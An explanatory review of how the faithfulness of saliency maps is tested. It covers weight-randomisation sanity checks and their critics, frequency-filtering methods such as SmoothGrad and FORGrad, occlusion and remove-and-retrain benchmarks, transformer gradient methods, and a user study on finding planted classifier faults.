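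The plain gradient still depends slightly on the image, because the image determines which ReLUs are on. In the random network that Nie and colleagues analyse, this leaves a faint trace of the image in the noise statistics, but the noise dominates it. Max-pooling and stride add their own patterns to plain gradients.

In a trained network, learned weights produce the grain, and the plain gradient changes when the network's decision changes. Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed drastically, but the guided backpropagation and deconvnet maps still showed the panda almost exactly as before.

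## What does passing or failing the randomisation test prove?

If a map stays the same when someone randomises the weights, it can't reflect what those weights had learned. If it changes, it depends on the weights but may still not be faithful. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, treats passing the test as a necessary condition for any explanation method. Some researchers go further and rank methods by how much their maps change. Critics have shown that the amount of change also depends on the signs of the values, the kind of data, the classification task and the noise in the map. These findings make the test a poor way to rank methods, but they don't overturn the case against guided backpropagation.

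### Signed and unsigned values

Integrated gradients passes the test on MNIST if the comparison keeps the signs of the values, because the correlation then falls to zero. Sundararajan and Taly still found a correlation of about 0.4 with absolute values and without the black background.

They traced the 0.4 correlation to the method's final multiplication by the image, which is the same before and after randomisation. When they compared maps made by multiplying an image by unrelated random numbers, the average correlation was 0.424, so the multiplication alone can explain the remaining similarity.

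The size of the values changed too. By completeness, the values in each map add up to the difference in score between the digit and a black image. This total approached zero as more layers became random. The pictures didn't show the drop, because the software stretched each map to the full range of brightness.

The best reply is that people judge these maps by eye rather than by correlation. Adebayo and colleagues found that the object's shape stood out even when colours showed the sign of each value. Sundararajan and Taly agree that the way these maps are displayed needs work, and say that their note doesn't show that the method is trustworthy.

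A signed correlation of zero is also easy to get. If you gave every pixel of a photograph a random plus or minus sign, then did it again with new signs, both results would still show the photograph, but their signed correlation would be about zero.

### Photographs and text

The same method can fail the randomisation test on photographs and pass it on text. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) ran integrated gradients on an Inception image classifier and on BERT, a language model they had trained further to tell positive sentences from negative ones. They ran the method with and without its final multiplication by the input.

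On photographs, the maps without the multiplication looked random from the third step of the cascade onwards, and their SSIM with the original maps was about half that of the ordinary version. On text, both versions changed, and their typical cosine similarity with the original maps was close to zero. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the researchers added up the values along each list to get one value per word. Positive and negative values tend to cancel in that sum, and the lists have no visible shape that could appear in a map.

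The test result on photographs also depends on the similarity measure. The Spearman correlation fell to about zero for both versions as soon as the output layer was randomised, so only SSIM distinguished them.

This evidence explains why integrated gradients can fail, but anyone who uses the ordinary version on photographs still has the problem. Kokhlikyan and colleagues sensibly advise users to compare their maps with and without the multiplication. This doesn't help with guided backpropagation, which never multiplies by the image.

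Kokhlikyan and colleagues also suggest that randomising the image network made its function rougher. If so, a map could change because the random network has noisier gradients, rather than because it has lost what the trained network learned. Their evidence is infidelity, a measure of how badly a map predicts changes in the score. For the version without the multiplication, infidelity rose from 0.0001 to about 17,900 partway through the cascade.

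But infidelity is a squared error in units of class score, so if the scores grow a thousandfold, it grows a millionfold. Max-Sensitivity, which measures how much a map changes when the image changes slightly, rose only from 0.26 to 0.36 at the same step. The rise in infidelity is therefore more likely due to a change in the scale of the scores.

### The choice of task

On some tasks, an untrained network and a trained one should give similar maps. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so if an untrained network responds to whatever is in the image, its map would highlight the digit, as a trained network's map should. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that similar maps on such a task are no evidence for or against the method.

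They treat the task as a confounder, something that affects both the trained network and the images used in the test. Their remedy is to average over several tasks:

effect on the map of image x = Σ (map from the trained network − map from a random network) · (probability of the task, given x)

In one of their extra tasks, half of the MNIST digits have their bottom half deleted, and the network has to tell whole digits from damaged ones. If this task and ordinary digit recognition are equally common, a whole digit comes from ordinary recognition with probability 2/3 and from the new task with probability 1/3. Suppose training changes a pixel's guided backpropagation value by 0 in ordinary recognition and by 0.6 in the new task. The average effect is then 0.2, so the method passes.

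Yona and Greenfeld also built images with several objects:

- **Digits and shapes.** They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each MNIST digit. One network learned to identify the addition and another to identify the digit, both with 99% accuracy.
- **Pairs of photographs.** They put two small ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. Only one photograph in each pair determined the label. A ResNet18 reached about 77% accuracy.

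In both cases, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object when the network had learned the task. For the pairs, networks not trained on the task highlighted both photographs. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer one method to the other, and may be too weak to distinguish between methods.

Their results do show that guided backpropagation depends at least partly on the network. This fits the earlier finding that its maps depend on the convolutional layers, which can learn to drop an irrelevant object.

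The argument about confounding is less convincing. The plain gradient changed on the same ordinary tasks where guided backpropagation didn't, so the task alone can't explain the difference. An average over tasks is also of little use to someone working on one task where the effect is zero. Yona and Greenfeld judged example maps by eye and didn't try randomising only the upper layers, the test on which guided backpropagation does worst.

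### Noise lowers the similarity score

Two unrelated noise maps get close to the best possible score in the test, as Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) prove in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. The result depends on the second factor in the SSIM formula given earlier,

(2k + c₂) / (v₁ + v₂ + c₂),

since the first factor is never larger than 1. For unrelated maps, the covariance k is zero on average. With variances v₁ and v₂ of 0.05 and c₂ = 0.0009, the factor is 0.0009/0.1009, or about 0.009. If the windows had a correlation of 0.4 instead, k would be 0.02 and the factor would be 0.41.

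Binder and colleagues show that no maps score lower on average than unrelated ones, unless their covariance is negative. They prove similar results for the Spearman correlation and for the mean squared difference, which they compute after rescaling each map so that its squared values average 1. Two unrelated maps with an average value of zero then differ by 1 + 1 = 2. In their tests, plain gradient and integrated gradients maps came close to 2, which they see as a possible sign of noise.

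Suppose two methods both show a pattern with variance 1 that survives randomisation. The first shows only this pattern, so its maps before and after randomisation have a correlation of 1. The second adds grain with variance 9, which changes completely with the weights, so its correlation is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. The second method looks far more sensitive to the weights, although it keeps the same pattern as the first.

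This is a strong argument against ranking methods by their scores, but it doesn't invalidate the plain gradient's pass. Computing the gradient twice on the same network and image gives the same map, including the grain, so if the map differs after randomisation, the change in weights caused the difference. Binder and colleagues accept that a map should respond to the weights, but they recommend using the test only to check whether it does, not to choose between methods that pass.

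### What a faithful map should keep

A faithful map should stay partly the same when only the upper layers become random, because the lower layers still determine which parts of the image can affect the score. Take four pixels and lower layers that compute h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₃:

| Upper layers | Class score | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 2h₁ − h₂ | (2, 2, −1, 0) |
| Random | −h₁ + 3h₂ | (−1, −1, 3, 0) |

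The lower layers ignore x₄, so its gradient is zero whatever the upper layers do. For a similar reason, the first two pixels always have the same value in the map. A method that changed either of these features would be wrong about the random network.

Binder and colleagues found this kind of persistence in a VGG-16. They kept the trained weights up to layer 12, randomised the rest and drew LRP maps with five sets of random weights. The maps still showed a flagstick, a ball, a hole and the outline of a fish, and still marked grass and the surface of a lake as unimportant.

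Strong activations in the untouched layers also tend to keep their influence. Suppose a unit with random weights adds up two groups with the same number of activations, and the activations in one group are ten times as large as those in the other. By their theorem, when the strong group's weighted total is positive, the weak group's exceeds it only about 3% of the time. The brightest regions of a map are therefore likely to stay bright.

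Skip connections preserve even more of the signal, because they carry part of it around the random weights. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the scores of the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original scores. The LRP maps barely changed, which is reasonable given how little the outputs had changed.

The skip-connection argument is strongest for tests that randomise one layer at a time. The cascade randomises the output layer first, and Hedström and colleagues found that this step alone cut accuracy on ImageNet to about 0.1%, which is chance.

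Features that persist in the lower layers after randomisation can explain some similarity between the maps, but not nearly identical maps. In the four-pixel example, the faithful gradient stays zero where it was zero and changes at every other pixel. Persistent features also can't explain the experiment by Sixt and colleagues, described earlier, in which guided backpropagation lost the information from the later layers even in trained networks, because those networks hadn't been randomised.

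### Occlusion gives the opposite ranking

Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the plain gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients when Binder and colleagues tested maps by hiding parts of the image. For each map, they chose the 30 patches with the highest average values and replaced them one by one with a blurred copy of the photograph. If the map is good, the network's confidence should fall quickly. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0.

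Zimmermann and Loho (2026) report a similar result. They replaced pixels in a ResNet18's input images with the average colour, starting with the ones each map ranked highest, and measured the total fall in the class score over the first 20% of pixels. Guided backpropagation scored 1.757, integrated gradients 1.226 and a random order 1.067 (higher is better).

The blurring test may favour guided backpropagation, because that method's maps mark edges, which blurring removes. Binder and colleagues didn't include an edge detector in the comparison, so we can't tell whether guided backpropagation would have beaten one. Averaging over patches can also put a grainy map with signed values at a disadvantage, because the positive and negative values cancel. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that occlusion is an imperfect test, since it creates implausible images and the results depend on how the image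 is altered.

Even if the occlusion results are right, they don't contradict a failed randomisation test. Suppose a network relies on the object's outline in 95 of 100 photographs and on the background in the other five. A method that always draws the outline would do well on the occlusion test on average. But it would also draw the outline in the five photographs where the network wrongly relied on the background, and it would still draw the outline after the output layer was randomised. The randomisation test checks whether a map changes when the network does, which occlusion can't show because it measures how well a map fits one working network.

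### Two revised tests

Hedström and colleagues proposed two replacements for the test in 2024 to deal with noise and surviving features. They call the original the model parameter randomisation test, or MPRT.

Smooth MPRT averages each method's maps over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them. If noise explained most of the differences between methods, this should have brought their scores much closer together. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The gradient methods' maps did look more alike after averaging, as Binder and colleagues would predict. Averaging can't remove all grain, though, because a fine pattern that is the same in every noisy copy would survive.

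They also reversed the cascade, starting with the layer nearest the input. Every method's maps then changed more, including those of guided backpropagation, and the gaps between methods shrank. The reversed order avoids the problem of features surviving in the lower layers, but it also makes the test easier for methods that ignore the upper layers, because it first disrupts the layers they depend on. The original order is a better test of whether a map reflects the final decision.

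Efficient MPRT replaces the comparison of two maps with a measure of complexity. It sorts each map's values into 100 bins and calculates the entropy,

entropy = −Σ p · ln p,

where p is the share of pixels in each bin. The score is the relative rise in entropy after all the weights become random. The idea is that a random network has nothing definite to explain, so a faithful map of it should be more disordered.

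For example, if eight pixels are split across four bins as 6, 2, 0 and 0 before randomisation, the entropy is 0.56. If each bin holds 2 pixels afterwards, the entropy is 1.39, and the score is (1.39 − 0.56)/0.56, or about 1.5.

This measure ranked guided backpropagation above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the 2018 order. But entropy ignores where the values are. Shuffling every pixel in a map leaves it unchanged, so the highlighted pixels could move from the dog to the grass and the score would be zero. The score also depends on the entropy of a method's maps before randomisation. With 100 bins the entropy can't exceed 4.6, so a method that starts at 4.0 can score at most 0.15, while one that starts at 2.0 can score up to 1.3. The new ranking is therefore weak evidence that guided backpropagation reflects the network better.

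The results for random maps are another reason for caution. Hedström and colleagues included these maps as a control that should come last. The random maps ranked lower than in the original test, but in some settings LRP-ε, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad ranked slightly below them. No method was best on every network and dataset.

Hedström and colleagues compared the tests by checking whether each one gave steady results after slight disturbances to the image or network and different results after severe ones. A perfectly reliable test would score 1. One of the revised tests came first in all 16 comparisons, but the improvement over the original was at most about 0.05 on ImageNet, and no test scored above 0.74 on any dataset.

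### How researchers use the test in 2026

Recent papers run different versions of the test, so their scores aren't comparable. *FedXCrop* used the full cascade, while Cedro and Chlebus randomised ten layers chosen at random. Zimmermann and Loho randomised only the last three layers and used three measures, which disagreed about which maps had changed:

| Method | HOG | Signed Spearman | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
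| SplitLRP, from an early layer | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.471 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.365 | 0.274 | 0.716 |
| SplitCAM, one version | 0.736 | 0.729 | 0.202 |

The SplitLRP maps hardly changed when measured by HOG and Spearman, while the DeepLIFT maps changed much more. SSIM gave the opposite ranking, with the SplitLRP maps changing more than the DeepLIFT maps.

A change in brightness could produce this result for SplitLRP. Suppose the second map is the first with every value multiplied by 2.5. The order of the pixels is the same, so the Spearman correlation is 1. If the small constants in SSIM are negligible, each of its two factors is about (2 · 2.5)/(1 + 2.5²) = 0.69, so the SSIM is about 0.48. Maps from a method that ignores the upper layers can still change in overall scale, so a moderate SSIM doesn't prove that the pattern depends on those layers.

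Zimmermann and Loho cite the criticism by Binder and colleagues and call the test a complementary diagnostic, but they still use it to rank methods. They say that SplitCAM (their variant of the Grad-CAM family) and a related gradient method have lower similarities than all the baselines and so depend exceptionally strongly on the learned weights. Only the SSIM results support this claim. Measured by HOG, every version of SplitCAM changed less than integrated gradients, which scored 0.303.

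### What each result justifies

Failing the test is good evidence against a method if its signed maps stay nearly identical when the upper layers are randomised. Such a failure is enough reason not to use the method to check a classifier's decisions or to look for faults in those layers. But it doesn't prove that the map marks the wrong part of the image, as the occlusion results show.

If the similarity is only moderate, a researcher should first check how much of it comes from multiplying by the input, from shared blank areas or from the lower layers. Comparing the trained network's maps for two classes is also useful, because it involves no random weights.

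A pass justifies much less. Researchers don't agree on how much a map has to change to pass. Hedström and colleagues say that every method they tested passes, including guided backpropagation, because all the maps changed to some degree. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* says that SmoothGrad passes, although its map for a randomised network looks like the output of a noisy edge detector.

A method could also pass without explaining anything. Random static would pass, even if it came from a random number generator seeded with the network's weights, so that a given network always produced the same map.

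A method that fails can also be modified to pass. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) does this for gradient × input and LRP by using the gradients of all the class scores, not just the chosen class's, so that the classes compete. The paper says only that this "possibly" improves the maps. It also calls for subtler tests, because randomising a layer or training on corrupted data changes a network drastically.

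## Does removing the high frequencies make the maps more faithful?

Removing high frequencies usually improves a gradient map's score on tests that hide or reveal parts of the image, at least for convolutional networks. These scores are limited evidence of faithfulness, because some of the tests give better scores to blurry maps whatever the network has learned, and a smoothed map describes a smoothed version of the network rather than the network itself. The two main methods also act on different frequencies, with SmoothGrad weakening high input-space frequencies and the newer FORGrad removing high spatial frequencies.

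### SmoothGrad as a band-pass filter

Averaging a wave over Gaussian noise lowers its height but keeps its shape. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the average of sin(2πω(x + ε)) is exp(−2π²σ²ω²)·sin(2πωx). Taking the gradient multiplies this by 2πω, so SmoothGrad multiplies the height of each wave in the class score by

2π · ω · exp(−2π²σ²ω²).

The factor ω gives more weight to fast waves and the exponential suppresses them, so their product is largest at an intermediate frequency, ω = 1/(2πσ). Mehrpanah and colleagues therefore describe the combination as a band-pass filter in their paper on spectral properties. The plain gradient already contains the factor ω, so the only change SmoothGrad makes to it is to remove fast waves.

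The table applies this to the earlier ripple example, f(x) = sin(2πx) + 0.05·sin(2π·40x). The last two columns give the gradients at its two neighbouring pixels, which have brightness 0.5 and 0.5125.

| Noise σ | Filter peaks at ω = | Slow wave in the gradient | Ripple in the gradient | Gradient at 0.5 | Gradient at 0.5125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no peak | 6.3 | 12.6 | +6.3 | −18.8 |
| 0.005 | 31.8 | 6.3 | 5.7 | −0.6 | −12.0 |
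| 0.02 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 0.00004 | −6.2 | −6.2 |

With σ = 0.02, the false contrast between the two pixels disappears, but the first pixel's gradient changes from positive to negative. So two SmoothGrad maps of the same network and image, made with different σ, can show opposite signs for that pixel. Both can be right, because each gives the average slope over a different range of brightness. Mehrpanah and colleagues warn against choosing the σ whose map matches what one expected to see.

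### SpectralLens

Mehrpanah and colleagues propose SpectralLens so that users don't have to pick a single σ. It computes squared SmoothGrad maps at many noise levels, drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and averages them. Averaging signed maps would work badly because opposite signs cancel. The three gradients at brightness 0.5 in the table, for example, average to −0.2, which makes the pixel look almost unimportant. A companion map, ArgLens, shows the noise level at which each pixel's squared value is largest. Mehrpanah and colleagues interpret a low level as a sign that the pixel's influence comes from rapid, less robust variation.

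The theory behind both maps relies on the incorrect formula for squared gradients mentioned earlier. The formula's derivation smooths the gradient and then squares it, whereas squared SmoothGrad squares before smoothing. SpectralLens therefore averages squared gradients over neighbourhoods of different sizes instead of balancing frequency bands as intended. This may still be useful.

A test on ImageNet removed the highest-ranked pixels and measured the class probability that remained, so lower is better. SmoothGrad scored 0.179, SpectralLens 0.169, and squared SmoothGrad at its usual noise level 0.157. SpectralLens makes the result less dependent on the noise level, but here it did slightly worse than squared SmoothGrad at the usual level.

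### FORGrad

FORGrad, the method that Muzellec and colleagues propose, filters spatial frequencies directly:

1. Compute the gradient and take its two-dimensional Fourier transform.
2. Set every component above a cut-off frequency to zero, then transform back.
3. Build the map from the filtered gradient. For gradient × input, for example, multiply it by the image.
4. Repeat this with many cut-offs on 1,280 ImageNet images, and keep the cut-off that gives the best average score.

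Each combination of network and method gets its own cut-off. Muzellec and colleagues then tested the filtered maps on 1,280 other images.

The score is insertion minus deletion, the same measure used earlier for the random blob. Insertion is the average class probability as pixels are added to a blank image in the order the map ranks them, and deletion is the average as pixels are removed from the full image in the same order.

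Suppose a network takes four pixels as input and gives the class a probability of 0.9 if pixels 1 and 2 are both present, 0.5 if only one of them is, and 0.1 if neither is. For a map that ranks the pixels 1, 2, 3, 4, insertion produces the probabilities 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, and the area under this curve is 0.70. Deletion produces 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, with an area of 0.30. The map's score is the insertion area minus the deletion area, or 0.40. The ranking 3, 4, 1, 2 scores −0.40.

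These are the results for ResNet50:

| Method | Original | With FORGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Gradient × input | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.31 | – |
| RISE | 0.41 | – |

Filtering helped most of the low-scoring methods and brought SmoothGrad's score close to that of RISE, which doesn't use gradients. The filtered plain gradient was also much faster than RISE, taking 0.89 seconds to produce maps for 100 images, compared with 626 seconds.

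Filtering improves the scores less consistently than Muzellec and colleagues suggest. VarGrad's score fell slightly, and on ConvNeXt the score of integrated gradients fell from 0.11 to 0.07. One of the available cut-offs removes nothing, so tuning the cut-off can't lower the average score on the images used for tuning. The scores therefore fell because the chosen cut-off didn't work as well on new images. On ViT, the plain gradient's score rose only from 0.09 to 0.10, although SmoothGrad's rose from 0.11 to 0.17.

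FORGrad did not change which methods passed the weight randomisation test on ResNet50. The plain gradient map still changes when the weights are randomised, even with the fine detail removed, so its coarse part must depend on the weights too. Guided backpropagation fails the randomisation test but, as in the earlier occlusion tests, outscores the plain gradient (0.35 to 0.28 after filtering).

### Does the test favour filtered maps?

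Muzellec and colleagues used the same faithfulness measure to choose FORGrad's cut-off frequency and to evaluate the filtered maps. Using separate images for the two steps guards against a cut-off that happens to suit the first set, but not against a flaw in the measure. They acknowledge a similar problem when they suggest that methods such as occlusion may beat gradients because those methods optimise something close to the measure. FORGrad now has the same advantage, because its cut-off was chosen to score well on that measure.

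*Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a model to produce maps that score well on insertion and deletion. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) also optimises the insertion curve directly, but then examines the network's hidden computation, because a few pixels can produce the right output through a different computation. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong method that can outperform leading methods on existing measures.

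The result also depends on what replaces the hidden pixels. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes the original test, in which insertion starts from a blurred photograph and deletion sets pixels to zero. Muzellec and colleagues used zero for both, then repeated the test with random noise. SmoothGrad's gain shrank from 0.14 to 0.03. Insertion improved for six of the seven gradient methods, but deletion got worse for five and better for one. Their main statistical analysis also found strong evidence of improvement for insertion (a Bayes factor of 11.33) but weak evidence for deletion (1.79).

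One likely reason is that the images given to the network during insertion are very unnatural. The first few hundred pixels inserted using a grainy map appear as specks on a blank background, while those inserted using a smooth map form a compact patch, which might contain a whole eye or ear. The network may recognise the patch sooner even if both maps highlight the same part of the photograph.

Muzellec and colleagues checked for such a bias by comparing their random blobs with maps that scattered the same pixel values over the image:

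| Map | Insertion | Deletion | Insertion minus deletion | μFidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random blob | 0.187 | 0.205 | −0.018 | 0.14 |
| Random scattered pixels | 0.179 | 0.138 | 0.041 | 0.31 |
| Plain gradient | 0.316 | 0.127 | 0.189 | 0.39 |

Random blobs scored slightly worse overall than random specks, so smoothness alone doesn't improve the score. But a randomly placed blob often misses the object. FORGrad blurs a map that is already roughly in the right place, and this control doesn't show how that affects the score.

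The μFidelity scores in the last column show a clearer bias. μFidelity is the correlation, across random sets of pixels, between a set's total map value and the fall in the class score when that set is blanked out. A map that ignores the network should score about zero, yet random specks reached 0.31, not far below the plain gradient. Filtering hardly changed the scores, which went from 0.40 to 0.39 for the plain gradient and from 0.45 to 0.44 for SmoothGrad. Muzellec and colleagues attribute this to the measure's bias towards fine detail. They may be right, but a measure with this bias can't show whether filtering makes the maps more faithful.

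### Retraining after removing pixels

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how much unnatural images can distort a deletion test. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the original fall therefore occurred because the altered images were unlike those the first network was trained on, since the remaining pixels still contained enough information to classify most of the images.

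In ROAR, the "remove and retrain" test described earlier, a larger fall in accuracy means a better map. The plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad did worse than a single gradient estimate, while squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad did far better than random.

SmoothGrad removes high input-space frequencies and did badly, while the two squared methods keep them and did well. This counts against the idea that maps improve because averaging removes those frequencies. Part of the reason for the results may be that SmoothGrad ranks pixels by signed values, so a pixel with a large negative gradient comes last even though changing it has a large effect on the score.

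An example from Hooker and colleagues shows how retraining can hide what the original model depended on. Only four of its 16 input numbers carry information about the label, but all 16 share a source of noise, and a linear model can use the other 12 to cancel it. They removed those 12 first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, and with retraining it didn't fall until they started removing the four informative numbers. They count this as a success for ROAR, because the ranking put useless inputs first. But the original model depended on those inputs, so the test without retraining describes that model better.

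*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) found that ROAR itself is biased toward smooth maps. On a dataset of bird photographs, the retrained network had an accuracy of 71% after a random half of the pixels was removed, and 28% after a random rectangle of the same area was removed. Neither choice of pixels used the network, but the rectangle scores much better on ROAR because it hides whole parts of the bird.

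They then blurred maps from several methods and baselines on three datasets. Blurring improved results in 76 of 81 comparisons on ROAR and in 78 of 81 on ROAD, a related test. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that smoothing one method's maps improved their ROAR results on CIFAR-10.

Blurring a finished map can't add information about the network, because the blur uses only the map. Song and colleagues prove that a ROAR score can improve even when processing destroys all the map's information about the network. In their example, an image has two random pixels and the label equals the first. A method gives the map (2, 1) for some networks and (1, 2) for others, so the map shows which kind of network it came from. If processing replaces both maps with (3, 2.5), ROAR always removes the first pixel,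 which is the best possible result, but the map is now the same for every network.

This means that a better ROAR score after filtering isn't enough to show that the map has become more faithful. But blurring doesn't necessarily make maps worse. Removing static from a radio recording makes the words easier to hear, even though it adds no information about the speaker.

### The explanation gap

Mehrpanah and colleagues approach the problem from the other side in their paper on the complexity-faithfulness trade-off, by measuring how far a smoothed map departs from the original gradient. If f is the network and g is the surrogate whose gradient a method displays, they define

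explanation gap = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇g(x)‖² dx, taken over the images.

The plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition. For the earlier eight-pixel classifier with gradient (2, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0), a low-pass filter gives (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1). Each entry differs from the gradient by 1, so the squared gap is 8 for every image.

A FORGrad-filtered gradient is also an exact gradient, taken at the original image, of the network combined with a filter in front of it that passes on only the smooth part of any change to the photograph. The filtered map therefore gives the network's exact sensitivity to smooth changes and contains nothing about fine ones. That may suit someone who wants to know which region supports a label, but not someone checking for adversarial attacks.

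For most methods the surrogate is only implicit, so Mehrpanah and colleagues use a substitute for the gap: the absolute difference between the map's Expected Frequency and the plain gradient's. These are their results for two convolutional networks trained on Imagenette, one with ReLUs and one with the smoother softplus function:

| Method | ReLU: Expected Frequency | ReLU: gap | Softplus: Expected Frequency | Softplus: gap |
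|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.202 | 0.000 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.394 | 0.005 | 0.204 | 0.002 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |
| LRP | 0.394 | 0.005 | undefined | undefined |

On the ReLU network, the three methods with the smoothest maps have by far the largest gaps. The gaps are much smaller on the softplus network, where guided backpropagation has no gap because the network has no ReLUs.

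Grad-CAM also has the largest gap on a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, at 0.130. The paper prints Grad-CAM's Expected Frequency as 1.133, which appears to be a misprint for 0.133. The reported gap matches the difference between 0.133 and the plain gradient's 0.263, and the lower value also fits the paper's description of Grad-CAM maps as smooth.

The substitute measures how much a method smooths, not how unfaithful it is. If you moved every highlight in a map from the dog to the grass, the Expected Frequency could stay the same, leaving a gap of zero. Mehrpanah and colleagues list this insensitivity to shifts as an advantage, but it is a serious weakness in a measure of faithfulness. Integrated gradients has a gap of only 0.007, although its maps can differ from the plain gradient at every pixel. The full definition doesn't have this problem, but it counts any departure from the plain gradient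 as a loss, including one that corrects for saturation.

Another option is to keep the fine detail but show it separately. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2025) takes the gradient with respect to wavelet coefficients instead of pixels. Wavelets are small wave patterns of different sizes, each at a particular place in the image. For two pixels, the simplest version replaces x₁ and x₂ with a coarse coefficient, (x₁ + x₂)/√2, and a fine one, (x₁ − x₂)/√2. A score of 2x₁ has the pixel gradient (2, 0), which becomes (1.41, 1.41) for the coarse and fine coefficients. A low-pass filter would discard the second value, but here the user can see that the score depends equally on both scales. In one example, the map for an elephant marks fine texture, contours and coarse edges around the trunk and ears.

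### Filtering transformer gradients

FORGrad's small gains on ViT suggest that transformers need a different remedy. DAVE, from Wróbel and colleagues, starts from the fact that a transformer layer multiplies its input by weights that themselves depend on the input. Leaving out constants, a layer computes L(x)·x, and its derivative has two parts:

L(x) + (the rate at which L changes) · x.

The second part can be much larger than the first. Suppose L(x) = 1 + 0.05·sin(2π·40x). At x = 1, L is 1 but its rate of change is 12.6, so the full derivative of L(x)·x is 13.6. DAVE keeps only the first part, which is 1. It does this in every layer, which amounts to treating the attention weights and other input-dependent factors as constants in the backward pass.

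DAVE then makes 50 copies of the image, rotates each by up to 20 degrees in either direction and adds a little noise. It computes a map for each copy, rotates the maps back and averages them. Features of the object line up again, but a grid caused by the network's patches ends up at a different angle in each map, so averaging weakens it. Finally, DAVE multiplies the average by the image, which can bring the photograph's edges into the map.

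Wróbel and colleagues tested whether the highest point of each map fell on the right object. On ViT-B/16, DAVE scored 60.2%, against 32.7% for gradient × input, 34.3% for SmoothGrad and 58.4% for the best competing method. Its lead over the best competitor was larger on DeiT-III, a newer transformer, at 65.8% against 53.8%. DAVE also did best when they removed pixels from least to most important, because the class probability fell more slowly than with the other maps. The first test measures only location, and the second has the usual problem that removing pixels produces unnatural images.

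*LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) also holds attention weights constant in the backward pass, but does not average over altered images. It holds them constant because some transformer layers stop gradient × input from adding up to the score. For instance, layer normalisation rescales its inputs to a standard spread, so doubling them all leaves the output almost unchanged. Gradient × input then adds up to about zero, even if the output is large.

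In their deletion test on ViT-B and ImageNet, where a higher score is better, this correction raised gradient × input only from 34.4 to 38.6, but it raised FullGrad+, which also collects contributions from inside the network, from 44.2 to 63.1. The small gain for gradient × input suggests that much of DAVE's advantage comes from averaging over rotated and noisy copies of the image, though the two papers used different tests.

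Both methods leave out the influence a pixel has by changing the weight the network gives to other pixels. For example, if the score is L(x₁)·x₂, the first pixel only sets the weight on the second. Changing x₁ can change the decision, but holding L constant gives x₁ a value of zero.

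## Can people use the maps to find a model's mistakes?

Saliency maps can help confirm a mistake that someone already suspects, such as a network relying on the background of a photograph. In experiments, the maps did not reliably help people who didn't know what to look for. On chest X-rays, the maps usually mark disease less accurately than radiologists do.

### Four planted faults

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted four kinds of fault in image classifiers and compared the maps from up to 15 methods. They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells a dog-breed classifier. The testers saw photographs, the network's predictions, and maps from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients. They rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the network. For a network without faults, the median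 rating was 4 with the plain gradient, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients.

| Fault | Maps | Testers |
|---|---|---|
| All birds shown against sky, all dogs in a bamboo forest | Highlighted the background | Unsure (medians 2, 2 and 3) |
| 10% of training labels wrong | Looked much the same as with correct labels | Rejected the network because of its predictions |
| Learned weights replaced by random ones | Guided backpropagation and similar methods ignored the upper layers | Rejected the network because of its predictions |
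| Images of an unfamiliar kind | Sometimes looked like maps from a suitable network | Rejected the network because of its predictions |

(The bird and dog photographs come from the comparison of maps. The testers saw equivalent faults in the dog-breed classifier.)

The maps were most useful for showing that a network had learned to classify pictures by their backgrounds. It classified 97% of pictures correctly when they showed only sky or bamboo. Most testers noticed that the maps for the faulty dog-breed classifier highlighted the wrong part of the image, but some recommended the classifier anyway.

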